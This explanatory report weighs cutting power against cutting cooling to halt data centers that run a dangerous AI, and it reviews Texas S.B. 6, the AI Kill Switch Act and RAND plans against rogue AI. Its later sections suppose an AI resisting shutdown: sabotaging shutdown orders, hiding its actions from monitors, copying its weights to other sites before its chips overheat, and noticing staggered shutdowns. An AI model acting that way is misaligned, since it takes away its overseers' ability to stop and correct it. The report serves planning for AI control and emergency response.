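An authority might order a shutdown on evidence that later proves wrong, so it matters how easily the operator can restart the machines. Staff can reconnect disconnected racks and load the latest checkpoint, but after a cooling cut they may first have to find and replace heat-damaged parts.

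Damage would also be a poor way to keep a dangerous system off. It's unpredictable, and the GPUs aren't necessarily the parts most likely to fail. If the shutdown has to last, staff can lock the power switches in the off position or remove the hardware.

Heat can also destroy evidence. Investigators would want the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the records of what it did. Both are on storage devices that could fail, as the disks at St Thomas' Hospital did.

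A power cut is also easier to check, because an inspector can confirm with a meter that a disconnected rack draws no electricity.

Stopping a data center's cooling is more selective than cutting its power when the power cut would black out a whole district. A blackout could affect homes, traffic signals and clinics that have nothing to do with the data center, while stopping the cooling plant affects only the buildings it serves. Stopping the cooling is no more selective if the utility can disconnect the data center alone, which is more likely for a very large site with its own high-voltage connection. Either way, the site's customers lose their computing, and in London those affected included two hospitals.

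### Who controls the equipment

Many companies rent data center space and install their own computers. With air cooling, the landlord supplies cool air and the tenant runs the servers, but Davis and Bizo found no agreed division of responsibility for liquid cooling. They describe four possible boundaries between the building's staff and the staff who run the computers. At one extreme, the building's staff only deliver water to the CDUs; at the other, they are responsible for the coolant connections at every server.

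Davis and Bizo expect many operators to put the boundary at the CDU's water connection, because manufacturers often sell racks with their own CDUs and may refuse to approve other equipment. The landlord could then stop the water to the CDUs but would have no authority over the CDUs themselves. Stopping the water might take minutes instead of seconds to slow the chips, and other tenants' equipment on the same facility loop would overheat too. The landlord also supplies the tenant's electricity and could cut that without affecting the neighbors.

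| Who | Power they could cut | Cooling they could cut | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the computers | Servers and racks | Any CDUs it controls | May be unwilling, or may have lost access |
| Landlord | Feeds to a tenant or a hall | The facility loop, and sometimes the CDUs | The tenant's contract |
| Electricity supplier | The grid connection | Only cooling that has no backup power | Batteries, generators and the need for legal grounds |
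| Water supplier | None | Make-up water for cooling towers | Stored water, and no effect on dry coolers |
| Court or government | None directly, but may be able to order others to act | The same | Needs legal authority and someone to carry out the order |

A court would probably order the operator to stop the AI system and leave the method to the operator's engineers. Such an order would need a case, a judge and someone to deliver it, so it is better suited to a dispute over whether a system should run than to an emergency that unfolds within minutes.

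### A Texas law for disconnecting large sites

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) gives utilities a legal and physical way to disconnect large electricity users. According to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*, the state's grid operator can use this power, nicknamed the "kill switch", to disconnect data centers remotely when the grid is under extreme stress.

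The law covers sites that connect at transmission voltage, the high voltage of long-distance power lines, after 31 December 2025. Before connecting one, the utility must have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, for cutting the site's demand during firm load shed, the forced disconnection of customers when a grid is short of power. The utility must coordinate the cut with the customer as far as feasible. Critical industrial users and critical natural gas facilities are exempt.

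The law's text sets no 75 MW minimum for this rule, although Utility Dive reports one. In *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, the law firm Butler Snow also reads the rule as covering all non-critical sites at that voltage.

The 75 MW threshold applies to other parts of the law, and regulators can lower it for one of them. That part requires sites above the threshold to tell their utility about any backup generators that can meet at least half of their demand. When the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, has used up nearly all its other options, it can have the utility order these sites either to run their generators or to use less power. A data center can therefore comply by starting its generators, and its GPUs keep running.

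ERCOT can also pay large sites to reduce demand voluntarily, but it must give them at least 24 hours' notice, so this option would be of little use against a dangerous AI system.

Both compulsory powers depend on a shortage of electricity, so S.B. 6 doesn't appear to authorize anyone to disconnect a data center because of what its computers are doing. Its practical effect may matter more, because utilities will have the means to disconnect an individual site and ERCOT will know which of the largest sites have enough generators to keep running. Another law could authorize officials to use that capability and information in an AI emergency.

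How much this covers depends on what gets built. Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects In Texas* (2025) reports that 205 gigawatts of large new loads were waiting to connect to ERCOT's grid in October 2025, up from 56 gigawatts a year earlier. Data centers made up 70% of the total. Regulators were still writing the detailed rules then.

A federal proposal could make grid disconnection less useful. The GRID Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require data centers to get their power from sources separate from the grid (Davidson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would force data centers to find own power sources*). A utility can't cut power to a site it doesn't supply, so officials would have to go to whoever ran the site's power plant. S.B. 6 covers a related case, in which a large new customer takes power directly from an existing plant. It lets regulators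 require the customer to reduce its demand during certain events.

S.B. 6 has no provision on cooling, and its only section on water suppliers is about letting them generate electricity. A supplier elsewhere might be able to restrict a data center's water during a drought, but drought rules exist to save water, and using one to stop an AI system would take many hours and might fail in court.

### A proposed federal shutdown power

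The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

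Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers for an order. They include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, as well as unintended behavior that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order has to be proportionate to the danger, so officials might first tell the company to limit access or reduce the system's computing power.

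The company would then carry out the order itself, because the bill gives the government no direct way to shut systems down. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to a federal appeals court, but the restrictions would stay in force while the request for reconsideration was pending. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The measures that Anadolu lists act on the AI service and its computing resources. They include refusing new requests, blocking accounts and shutting down the model, and none involves a building's power or cooling. A company might still disconnect its racks to comply. Withdrawing cooling would suit the bill's requirements poorly, since the company must preserve the model's weights and operational records and confirm that the measures are in place. Officials could check this through operational data or an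 inspection.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, which prompted the bill, began inside one of OpenAI's tests and involved an unreleased model. Lieu argues that the government currently lacks a clear authority and process for shutting down a rogue model, and the bill would still supply one despite these gaps. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026.

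### What plans for stopping a rogue AI include

Published plans give less attention to physically shutting down data centers than the simplicity of doing so might suggest. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. It leaves out cutting power to data centers because it covers only options with global reach that the United States could carry out alone and quickly. It doesn't discuss cooling.

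The three options that Vermeer's paper does cover all look worse than a power cut at a known site. One is detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Buildings might still shield the computers inside, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. The paper concludes that where authorities can identify specific targets, they would probably do better with something less destructive, such as cutting power to a data center cluster or a region.

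Another option is to shut down the Internet, which could slow the AI's spread and stop its copies from coordinating. Vermeer doubts this would work fully, because the Internet has so many alternative routes. A shutdown would also leave each copy running, so authorities would still need a way to stop the machines. The remaining option is to release specialized AI programs that delete the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. These programs don't exist yet, and people could lose control of them too.

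Vermeer argues that countries should plan together so that they can respond locally, regionally and nationally instead of relying on one drastic global measure. Shutting down individual data centers would fit such a plan, though the paper doesn't analyze that option.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is mainly about rivalry between states. It argues that major powers can deter one another from racing for dominance through AI because each could disable the others' projects. It briefly mentions data-center cooling as a possible target but doesn't compare it with electrical power. Sabotaging another country's data center could provoke retaliation and escalate into war. Each state would also have to judge its rivals' progress, and a mistake might lead it to act against a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

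The same paper recommends tracking advanced chips through shipment monitoring, inventories and location features. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that authorities can't inspect or shut down hardware unless they know where it is. They also have to know which system is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in the exercise was working out who or what was behind the attack.

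### When the AI runs at several sites

An AI system running at several sites can survive losing any one of them, whether that site loses cooling or power. Widely used models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in multiple data centers. A system trying to avoid a shutdown might also copy itself to other companies' computers, if it could break into them.

The usual reply is that a partial halt still buys time. How much time depends on how quickly the system can replace what it lost. If its computing power doubles at a steady rate, the delay is:

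delay = d × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f))

Here d is the doubling time and f is the share of its computing that the authorities halt. The table uses an illustrative doubling time of seven days and assumes that the halted machines stay off.

| Share of computing halted | Time until the system is back to its earlier size |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 days |
| 50% | 7 days |
| 90% | 23 days |
| 99% | 47 days |

Stopping one of five equal sites would gain a little over two days. That could be enough time to find the other four, but the delay would achieve little if nobody was ready to use it. The gain is larger if the system can't get more hardware, because it then stays at the reduced size until the site recovers.

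A partial halt is most effective when one site is doing something the others can't. Training a large model takes thousands of closely linked GPUs, and few sites have them. A job with 10 days left would need 20 days on a cluster half as powerful, plus the time to move its checkpoint and restart. If the authorities had also secured the checkpoints, the job might have to start over.

The reply is weaker for cooling than for power because an overheating site keeps working for a while. For example, sending a full copy of a one-terabyte model elsewhere over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take 80 seconds. If the operator turned off only the chillers, the example hall's chips would run normally for about 2 to 9 minutes, long enough to send at least one copy. Stopping the coolant pumps would leave about a minute before the GPUs shut down, and air-cooled storage servers could keep sending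 files after that. Disconnecting the network first would solve the problem for either method, and is another of the local measures that Vermeer leaves out.

Shutting down the sites one at a time could also warn the system, if it could detect that some of its copies had disappeared. Operators would do better to shut down every site at once. This is easier with power switches, which all take effect almost immediately, than with cooling cuts, which would stop some sites much sooner than others.

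Authorities should not necessarily shut down every site. Vermeer points out that defensive AI programs could have whole data centers available to them, while a rogue system might have to steal its computing power. If authorities shut down shared data centers indiscriminately, they could lose computers they need for the response.

An order of the kind the AI Kill Switch Act would allow could make a developer stop a model at every site the company runs, without cutting power or cooling. It wouldn't stop stolen copies running on other people's machines. Officials would need to find each of those sites and someone there who could disconnect it.
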